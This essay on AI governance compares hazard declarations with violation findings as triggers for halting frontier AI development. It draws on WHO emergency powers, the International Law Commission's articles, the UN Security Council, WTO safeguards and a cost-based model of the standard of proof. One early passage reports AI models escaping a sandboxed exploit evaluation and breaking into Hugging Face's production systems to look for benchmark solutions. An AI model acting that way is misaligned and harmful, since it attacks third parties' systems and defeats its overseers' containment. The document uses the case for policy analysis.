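# Declaring a hazard or finding a violator: two models for triggering a halt to AI development

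## What a halt trigger is and why its form matters

A halt trigger is the decision or event that, under an agreement, obliges the parties to stop specified AI training or deployment. Governments and companies may be willing to promise to stop if AI systems become too dangerous, but the promise takes effect only when someone decides that this has happened. The decision can be a finding that a danger exists or that a party has broken its commitments, and international organisations already make decisions of both kinds.

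The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) whether or not any country has done wrong. This power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on reporting and responding to cross-border health risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can find that a particular state has not met its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepted inspection.

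### Developers, evaluations and thresholds

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. Few organisations do this, partly because the equipment is so expensive. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. An agreement to halt would therefore have to cover a few organisations and the states that host them.

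A halt may cover training, deployment, or both. Training produces a model, and deployment puts it to use, either with customers or inside the company that made it.

Developers learn what a model can do through capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. One evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI said the models were intent on solving the benchmark and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,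 OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a halt that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability at which new duties begin. So far, such thresholds come mostly from AI companies' own policies on severe risks. The first of these policies appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one. OpenAI has pledged in its policy to pause development at the top tier, called "critical", until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought that the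 Hugging Face episode may have crossed that threshold. Nolan reports that, at the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had been crossed.

That pledge already resembles a conditional halt. But each company decides for itself whether it has crossed the line, and no other company has to stop if it has.

### Caps, pauses and conditional halts

People who want to slow AI down have proposed different measures under similar names. A permanent cap is a limit with no end date, such as a ban on training runs above a given size. An unconditional pause begins at once, or on a fixed date, and runs for a set time. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2026 Fithian, the philosopher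 Wesley Holliday and over twenty colleagues proposed a stop of perhaps ten years, which governments would enforce by having manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

Under a cap or an unconditional pause, nobody has to declare a danger after the agreement takes effect. The parties settle that question when they sign, and then they only have to check that nobody cheats. Fithian and Holliday explain in their interview with Nautilus that they study a case in which the United States and China both already want to pause, and each needs only proof that the other is doing so.

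Under a conditional halt, the parties carry on as before and must stop only when an agreed condition is met. This lets people who disagree about whether the danger has arrived agree on what to do when it does. But it postpones their disagreement until someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, probably in a hurry and with a great deal of money at stake.

A condition can also determine when a halt ends. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories. Such a prohibition would not need a hazard declaration to begin, but someone would have to decide when the consensus had been reached.

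### The two templates

A conditional halt can rest on either of two kinds of decision, each with its own logical form:

- Hazard declaration: condition X exists, therefore all covered parties do Y.
- Violation finding: party P failed duty D, therefore party P must do Z.

A hazard declaration is an authoritative decision that a dangerous condition exists, regardless of who caused it or whether anyone broke a rule. A violation finding is an authoritative decision that a named party failed to meet an obligation it had accepted.

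Suppose an agreement had been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. For a hazard declaration, X might be the existence of a model that can leave a secure test environment and attack a live system without being told to. Y might be a requirement that every frontier developer stop training anything more capable until containment improves. OpenAI would be involved in the decision only as the source party, meaning the developer or state whose activity or territory gives rise to the hazard. For a violation finding, D might be a duty to keep models under test off the open internet. Z might be an order for OpenAI to suspend such tests and admit inspectors, while Anthropic, Google and Meta would keep training.

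The form of a halt trigger matters mainly because it determines who has to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) sums up a view now common in the industry: the pace of progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but no single laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. If a halt binds only the developer at fault, its rivals gain ground while it stands still, and a developer that expects this has a reason to dispute or hide the evidence. A field-wide halt, which binds every covered developer including those that have not crossed the threshold, removes most of that disadvantage. But it also burdens companies that did nothing wrong, and they and their governments can be expected to ask for strong proof before accepting it.

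The two models also require different evidence. Declaring a hazard requires facts about what a system can do or has done, while finding a violation requires facts about a party's conduct and a written duty clear enough to tell whether the party broke it.

Six questions bring out what any particular design does with these choices.

| Question | Hazard declaration | Violation finding |
|---|---|---|
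| What does the decision establish? | That condition X exists | That duty D went unmet |
| About whom? | No one in particular | A named party |
| On what evidence? | Facts about systems and their effects | Facts about conduct, set against the text of the duty |
| By whom? | A deciding body with authority to judge danger | A deciding body with authority to judge the parties |
| With what consequence? | All covered parties do Y | Party P must do Z |
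| How does it end? | The danger passes, or the parties bring it under control | Party P returns to compliance |

The deciding body is the person or group with the power to declare a hazard or find a violation. It could be a single official, a panel of scientists or a group of governments that votes, and the templates do not specify which. The question about evidence includes the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before the deciding body may act. A low standard risks halting development over a false alarm. If the standard is high, the halt may come after the damage, which is a particular worry with AI because capabilities can advance a long way during a careful inquiry.

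### Why the question is live

In the second half of 2026, the largest AI companies and the American and Chinese governments took steps towards some kind of joint control over advanced AI. As of early December, none of them had decided who would declare that a halt is due.

Staff at frontier developers acted first. On 28 July more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and gives the number as 1,224. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance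 tools" for pacing the frontier, but they did not ask for a pause.

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Relatively few employees signed. Andrew Trask compared the names on the letter's website with LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

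The danger that the signatories describe fits a hazard declaration, in which the whole frontier slows when capabilities outrun control, whoever is responsible. But they don't specify a threshold for when this has happened, or a body to decide that it has. They also disagree about who should decide. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, The Decoder reports. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes, not individual laboratories, to decide the pace. His colleague Dean Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The signatures therefore don't imply support for any one halt trigger, or even for a halt.

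By then, American officials had restricted individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. In the GPT-5.6 case, at least, officials acted on what the model could do, as in a hazard declaration, but restricted one company, as they would after finding a violation. A developer in that position cannot easily predict what will stop a release or what will end the restriction.

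The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It provides for four layers of control in each company:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
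- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

This is closer to the second template, because it concerns what each company ought to do. But a company can be found in violation only if it has a duty, and the accord is voluntary. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, words that no one could hold them to. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. The accord also sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, so two companies could pass their audits on different grounds.

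Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and added dates to the commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by that January date to review its compliance with the accord. This review by a committee of the company's own board is the closest thing in the arrangement to a violation finding, and no consequence has been announced for a company found non-compliant.

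Firmer duties may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Clayton has said that developers are responsible when their systems hack websites, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. A reporting duty would give a future deciding body some of its evidence, but would not by itself oblige anyone to stop.

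In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a direct line for serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that either side could use the line to warn the other promptly, and that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The details of the line were still to come when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

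The Shenzhen meeting did produce one substantive understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced it on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. It covers how armed forces use AI but does not cover AI training.

At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). The two statements are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but not to terms that Washington and Beijing set between themselves. On that reading, a bilateral halt trigger remains possible, but a deciding body above the two governments, similar to the WHO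 or the IAEA, would be much harder to set up.

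## Hazard without violation, and violation without hazard

Under the two templates, a hazard exists if condition X holds. A violation exists if party P had accepted duty D, D was in force when P acted, and P's conduct fell short of D. Neither definition refers to the other, so all four combinations of hazard or no hazard with violation or no violation are possible.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law, points out in its work on hazardous activities (2001) that a perfectly safe reservoir may become dangerous after an earthquake. The people downstream are then at risk, though nobody has broken a rule. In the opposite case, a state promises in a treaty to enact a uniform law and fails to do so. This is a breach even if no other state can point to any damage, according to the Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally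 Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001).

The Corfu Channel incident of 1946 involved both a hazard and a violation. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice held that Albania knew or must have known about the mines and had done nothing to warn other states. Lawful activities that have small effects on neighbouring countries involve neither. The Commission regards such effects as tolerable so long as they are not "significant".

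| | No duty broken | Duty broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | An earthquake makes a lawful reservoir unsafe | Albania gives no warning of mines in its waters |
| **No danger** | A lawful factory sends traces of smoke over the border | A state fails to pass a law it promised, and nobody suffers |

An AI developer might follow every agreed procedure and then discover that its new model has a dangerous capability nobody foresaw. Another might report a training run two weeks late, although the resulting model is weaker than many already on sale. If only a violation can trigger a halt, the late reporter may have to stop while the dangerous model stays in use. The late report has no consequence if a halt requires a hazard. The EU's AI Act has a separate provision for systems that comply with the law but still present a risk.

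In practice, hazards and violations often occur together, because lawmakers impose duties to prevent hazards. Drafters can also link the two deliberately. For example, a state that has undertaken to prevent a certain event violates that duty if the event occurs. An AI agreement could forbid anyone to possess a model with a specified capability, so that proof of the hazard would usually also prove a violation. But declaring a hazard would then mean accusing the developer of a violation, which would give the developer a strong reason to contest the declaration.

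### The International Law Commission's two texts

The Commission decided in the 1970s that it could not treat harm from lawful activities together with responsibility for wrongful acts, because the two have different legal bases. It completed a text on each in 2001.

Under the articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Damage and intent matter only if the particular obligation makes them part of the breach. The obligation must also have been in force for the state at the time, so a deciding body could not find that a state violated a new AI treaty through a training run that finished before the treaty bound it.

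Attributing a violation to a state would be difficult with AI, because private companies train most frontier models. A company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls that conduct or later adopts it as its own. Otherwise, the state is responsible for its own failures, such as not supervising the company as it had promised.

The consequences fall on the state at fault. Article 30 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), in an unofficial reprint by the Centre for International Law, requires that state to stop the act if it is continuing. The state must still perform the duty it breached and make reparation for any injury. An injured state may also take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer to induce it to comply.

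A state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act, and danger alone gives it only a narrow excuse for breaking its obligations. It may plead necessity if breaking them is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". Even then, the plea fails if the state contributed to the situation, so a government that had encouraged its own AI industry could find it hard to plead necessity.

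The articles on prevention apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that involve a risk of significant harm to other states. The Commission defines this risk by combining probability with magnitude, so it includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, though the harm need not be serious or substantial. Whether an activity carries this risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. If the same test were applied to AI, a model could pose a risk even if its developer did not know what it could do.

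The state of origin, where the activity takes place, then has a series of duties:

1. It must require its own prior authorisation for the activity, and extend the requirement to activities already under way.
2. It must base the decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other states.
3. If the assessment shows a significant risk, it must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding.
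4. If any of them asks, it must consult with them on preventive measures.

The affected states have no veto. If the consultations fail, the state of origin must take their interests into account, but it decides whether the activity goes ahead. The final text, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), allows any party to a dispute to request an impartial fact-finding commission.

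The state's underlying duty is one of due diligence, the care expected of a good government in proportion to the danger, and does not require it to guarantee that no harm will occur. After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence in regulating the industry. Such a failure is itself a violation, and the articles on responsibility apply to it, but it does not make the regulated activity unlawful.

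As a model for a halt trigger, the prevention articles define a hazard carefully but provide a weak response. They would lead to notification and talks, and the source party would still decide whether to stop.

Their coverage of AI is also uncertain. They apply only to harm through "physical consequences", which must follow from the nature of the activity by the laws of nature, not from an intervening policy decision. Harm from an explosion at a weapons store qualifies, but harm from a later decision to use the weapons does not. An AI agent that disables a foreign power grid is hard to classify because the damage is physical but software causes it. Basic questions of liability for cross-border AI harm also remain underdeveloped, according to Tran (2026) in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

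The UN General Assembly took note of both texts without turning either into a treaty, and by July 2015 states had concluded none based on the prevention articles, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. The duty to prevent environmental harm still binds states as customary law. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the standard is due diligence and called for a "stringent" version of it. An activity that is insignificant in isolation can still give rise to the duty, according to an analysis from the University of Auckland, because the risk comes from the sum of all emissions. Competition between AI developers could similarly create a danger for which no single company's training run is responsible.

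### Stopping something without accusing anyone

Two other parts of international law go further and attach real restrictions to a finding that involves no wrongdoing.

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". A threat to the peace, unlike an act of aggression, can exist without a culprit. Once the Council finds such a threat, it can adopt measures that bind every UN member. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and it obliged all states to pass laws keeping those weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It accused no state of a breach, so the resolution is very close to a template for a hazard declaration. In 2014 the Council also called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to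 international peace and security, although that resolution mostly urged states to act.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not limit the Security Council's power to act on threats to the peace, because under Article 59 they do not affect the UN Charter. The Council could therefore legally order every state to stop a kind of AI training after declaring it a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define a threat or set a standard of proof, so the Council can act early and on thin evidence. But any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, including the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers.

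Trade law has a smaller-scale equivalent. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a country may restrict imports of a product if a surge in them causes or threatens serious injury to its own industry, even if the exporters have done nothing wrong. But an anti-dumping duty requires a finding that particular exporters sold below the normal price. Safeguards must generally apply to imports from all countries, much as a field-wide halt would apply to all developers.

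Because the exporters are not at fault, the agreement limits what the importing country can do to them. A safeguard can last up to four years, or eight if extended. In urgent cases, the country can impose a provisional measure for up to 200 days based on a preliminary finding. The importing country is also expected to offer compensation, for instance by lowering other tariffs. If it doesn't, the exporting countries may eventually withdraw concessions of equal value. An AI halt could likewise have a time limit and include some payment to companies that had followed the rules.

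The weakness of safeguard tariffs is that the importing country decides for itself whether the conditions for them are met. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in November 2003 that they were unlawful, and President Bush lifted them the following month, after they had protected American steelmakers for about twenty months. A government that could declare an AI hazard on its own authority might likewise be tempted to find one in a foreign rival's model.

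### Whether precaution obliges states to act

Article 39 and the safeguards agreement permit a response to danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the stronger claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues base their argument on the precautionary principle. In the version adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but states have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it now extends to dangerous technologies in general. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all, but their disagreement would not excuse inaction under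 the principle.

They derive a positive duty from two sources. The first is due diligence, which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 applies even when evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The second is human rights law, which adds a duty to protect life and has tribunals that can hear complaints. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) also draws on due diligence to identify states' obligations in using AI.

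Nearly every step is open to dispute, as Druzin and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 2011 opinion identified only a "trend" towards making precaution customary law. In 2006 a WTO panel had observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as customary law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. Many lawyers also think it merely justifies restrictions that a state chooses to impose. On that reading, a government could defend a halt against a trade complaint even if most scientists thought the danger unlikely, but nobody could oblige it to order one.

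Sources also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want developers to show that their products are safe before releasing them, because developers hold most of the relevant information. But in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. The International Law Commission takes a position between the two, expecting the state of origin to carry a heavier burden in proving its own diligence than the states that complain.

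Other critics object to the policy itself. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Critics also cite Cass Sunstein, who has called strong versions of the precautionary principle paralysing because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

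The case for permission seems considerably stronger than the case for a duty. Governments that want a conditional halt may need only permission, since they can create the duty themselves by treaty. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty they describe is to regulate, and it gives a deciding body no threshold for how likely the danger must be before training has to stop.

### How sure the deciding body should be

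A simple calculation gives a first answer. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C the loss from a needless halt, and L the loss from a missed hazard, counting only losses that a halt would have prevented.

| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 0 | C |
| **No halt** | L | 0 |

The expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × L. Halting is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

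p > C / (C + L)

Assigning zero to a justified halt is a simplification, because such a halt also costs money. Subtracting that cost from L accounts for this.

Suppose C is 10 and L is 990. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. The bar is then 10/1,000, or 1%. If the deciding body thinks there is a 30% chance that the hazard is real, the expected loss is 7 from halting and 297 from carrying on.

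A violation finding needs a different threshold, because a mistaken one may bring sanctions on an innocent state or drive it out of the agreement. If the deciding body wants to be 90% sure before it names a violator, the same formula implies that it considers a false accusation nine times as bad as letting a real violator go. The 90% figure is again an illustration, but few governments would accept inspection if the body could find them in violation on much weaker suspicion.

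With these figures, a body that can only find violations has to wait until it is 90% sure, while a hazard declaration is worth making once the body is 1% sure. Between 1% and 90%, only a body that can declare hazards can act. Much of the evidence about AI may fall in this range, because a worrying test result could often have an innocent explanation.

The comparison is straightforward only if both decisions depend on the same fact, as they would under a ban on possessing a model with capability X. Usually they depend on different facts. An inspector may be 99% sure that a developer filed a report late but see almost no chance of danger. In that case only a violation finding is justified, even if the threshold for declaring a hazard is low.

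The main objection to a low bar is that it invites false alarms. A body that declares a hazard whenever the probability reaches 1% will be wrong 99 times out of 100 in the cases that only just qualify. The expected losses and savings balance, because 99 needless halts lose 990 and the one justified halt saves 990. But developers and governments are unlikely to tolerate that many needless halts. After a few, they may ignore the next declaration or leave the agreement. Errors in AI evaluations would make the problem worse.

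The formula can account for lost trust by including it in C, the harm done by a needless halt. If each needless halt does a further 90 units of damage to future compliance, C rises to 100 and the probability needed to justify a halt rises to about 9%. A less harmful first step lowers that probability. A short pause for further tests might do only 1 unit of harm, and then a probability of about 0.1% would justify it. The 200-day provisional safeguard follows roughly this logic. A country can impose it on a preliminary finding because it ends soon.

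L will probably be the hardest number to agree on. With C at 10, someone who puts the loss from a missed hazard at 90 should want a bar of 10%, and someone who puts it at 9,990 should want 0.1%. If L stands for human extinction, the bar may fall so low that almost any suspicion justifies a halt, which is close to the paralysis that Sunstein describes. The parties would therefore do better to negotiate the percentage itself before they sign. Two governments that put L at 90 and 9,990 might both accept 2% then, but during a crisis each would probably insist on its own estimate.

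## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The WHO's member states adopted the current IHR in 2005. The 2003 SARS outbreak had shown that the older rules, which by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, were of little use against a new disease. The IHR now bind 197 states.

Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, describe the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as exclusive to the Director-General. Governments and the experts who advise him do not share it. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath called his 2016 article on the subject "Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola", but the power is limited, because each government decides how to respond once the Director-General has declared an emergency.

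### What counts as an emergency

Article 1 of the IHR defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that meets two conditions:

- It constitutes a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
- It potentially requires a coordinated international response.

A "public health risk" is only a likelihood of harm, and it is enough that a joint response might be needed. The Director-General can therefore declare a PHEIC before a disease has crossed any border. But the IHR do not specify how likely the harm must be or define "extraordinary", so the standard of proof depends on his judgement.

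The IHR define disease as any harmful illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", so a PHEIC could follow a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a chemical leak. The definition is broad enough that in 2023 more than 200 health journals asked the WHO to apply it to the climate and nature crisis.

### From the first report to the decision

The process usually begins in the country where the disease appears. Its officials work through Annex 2, a flow chart for deciding whether to notify the WHO. They must always report even one case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, including outbreaks of cholera, plague, yellow fever or Ebola, they answer four questions:

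1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, Article 6 requires the state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of its control measures. The threshold for notification is deliberately lower than the threshold for declaring a PHEIC, because states must report every event that "may" turn out to be one.

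The WHO can also act on other sources, such as press reports, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to send an initial reply. If the state then refuses the WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows. The WHO has no right to send inspectors without the state's consent.

Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes that a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is occurring must consult the affected state. If they agree, he asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, he also asks the committee whether there is a PHEIC. The affected state can put its case to the committee but has no veto.

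The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a standing roster of experts. At his request, the committee advises him on whether an event is a PHEIC and when to end one, according to the summary of Article 48 in a presentation by WHO (2023). Its advice does not bind him, but he must consider it along with the state's information, the Annex 2 flow chart, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risk to health, the risk of spread and the risk of interference with international traffic.

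After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations under Article 15. They can cover screening, quarantine, vaccination or the treatment of cargo, and can apply to every state or only some. They expire after three months unless he extends them, for up to three months at a time. For longer-lasting risks, the WHO can issue standing recommendations, which do not require a PHEIC. ASIL Insights (2024) notes that in practice the WHO mostly issues these after a PHEIC ends, as it did after COVID-19 and mpox.

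Frequent expiry forces the WHO to re-examine the evidence, but an emergency can still last for years. The PHEIC over polio, declared in May 2014, was still in force eleven years later. The second mpox emergency ran from August 2024 to September 2025. Premium Times' *Mpox no longer an international emergency, but risks remain* reports that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus ended it on the committee's advice after a sustained fall in infections and deaths. That same week, the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, decided to keep its own emergency in place.

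In the hazard template, X is the PHEIC and Y is a set of recommendations, which the IHR define as "non-binding advice". But states have some binding duties: one that goes further than the WHO recommends, and significantly disrupts travel or trade, must inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons. It must also review the measure within three months. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider the measure but cannot force the state to end it.

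### The pandemic emergency

In June 2024 the WHO's members added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, which came into force on 19 September 2025. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems to respond.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
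- It requires rapid, equitable and coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

For the first three, a high risk is enough. The Director-General follows the same procedure as for a PHEIC and must decide on both levels.

The new level gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, which it did not have in the IHR during COVID-19. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020 and called the disease a pandemic on 11 March, and governments seem to have reacted more to the second announcement. Lundgren and colleagues found that 101 of 180 states had declared a national state of emergency by 12 June 2020. Italy was the first, on 31 January, but nearly all the others acted between early March and early April.

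The figures suggest that in most countries the PHEIC alone did not prompt exceptional measures. The study does not claim that the word "pandemic" caused the rush. The virus was spreading quickly at the time, and governments were also copying their neighbours. A state of emergency is also a rough measure of response, because many governments can close schools or borders without declaring one.

Under the IHR, a pandemic emergency leads to the same non-binding recommendations as a PHEIC. Its effects could be stronger under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO members adopted in May 2025. Manufacturers that join the treaty's sharing scheme are to sign contracts with the WHO, under which they aim to give it access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. This is much closer to a halt trigger than anything in the IHR, because the manufacturers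 accept a specific duty in advance and the declaration activates it.

The new level also does not apply everywhere, because eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven said they did so only because they first needed their parliaments' approval, but the United States, Israel, Italy and Argentina appear to have had political reasons, chiefly concern for their sovereignty.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

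On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare form of Ebola, according to WHO's *Ebola outbreak in Africa*. Two days later WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) but determined that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

The Director-General did this before the Emergency Committee met. He said in remarks on 20 May, published by WHO (2026), that no Director-General had done so before, and Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* also describes it as a first. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points.

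Article 12 allows this order of events if the affected states agree, as both health ministers had. Under its second paragraph, the Director-General then has to seek the committee's advice only on recommendations. The order is harder to reconcile with the fourth paragraph, which requires him to consider the committee's advice when making his decision. The committee agreed with him two days later, so the question had little practical effect.

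WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026), gives reasons under each part of the definition. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, where officials also suspected 246 more cases and 80 deaths. Two travellers from the Congo had tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, within 24 hours of each other and with no apparent link between them. The disease had therefore already spread internationally. A joint response was needed, partly to find out how large the outbreak was.

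Much of the argument concerned what the WHO did not know. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many cases had gone undetected. Fighting and heavy movement of people in Ituri made further spread likely, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus. Tedros treated the uncertainty as a reason to act. A low standard of proof is meant to allow this, whereas a body that required firm proof of a large epidemic would have waited for more tests.

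In its declaration, the WHO did not say which condition for a pandemic emergency was missing. It was most likely wide geographical spread, because the WHO rated the risk as high for the region and low for the world.

The first temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. As set out in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), they differed according to each state's risk:

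- The Congo and Uganda were to monitor patients' contacts for 21 days, screen departing travellers, and prevent cases and their contacts from travelling abroad except for medical evacuation.
- Neighbouring states were to prepare laboratories and response teams, and to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours.
- All other states were to be ready to detect and treat infected travellers. The WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to people from the affected countries.

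Every state was also to report quarterly on what it had done.

The committee met again on 18 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that Tedros kept the PHEIC in place, again found no pandemic emergency, and issued new recommendations on 24 August. The committee met a third time on 17 November, and another set of recommendations followed on 25 November, according to RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026). Each new set appeared within two days of the previous set's three-month limit. In the latest set, WHO asks for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, better infection control in hospitals, and closer checks on travellers who may have been exposed. When it announced the set on 27 November, WHO (2026) also called for better security.

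By then the epidemic was far larger. Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* cites WHO figures of more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths in six months, with 400 to 500 new infections a week. It was the Congo's largest Ebola outbreak and the second-largest anywhere. Attacks on health workers, supply shortages and unpaid wages slowed the response.

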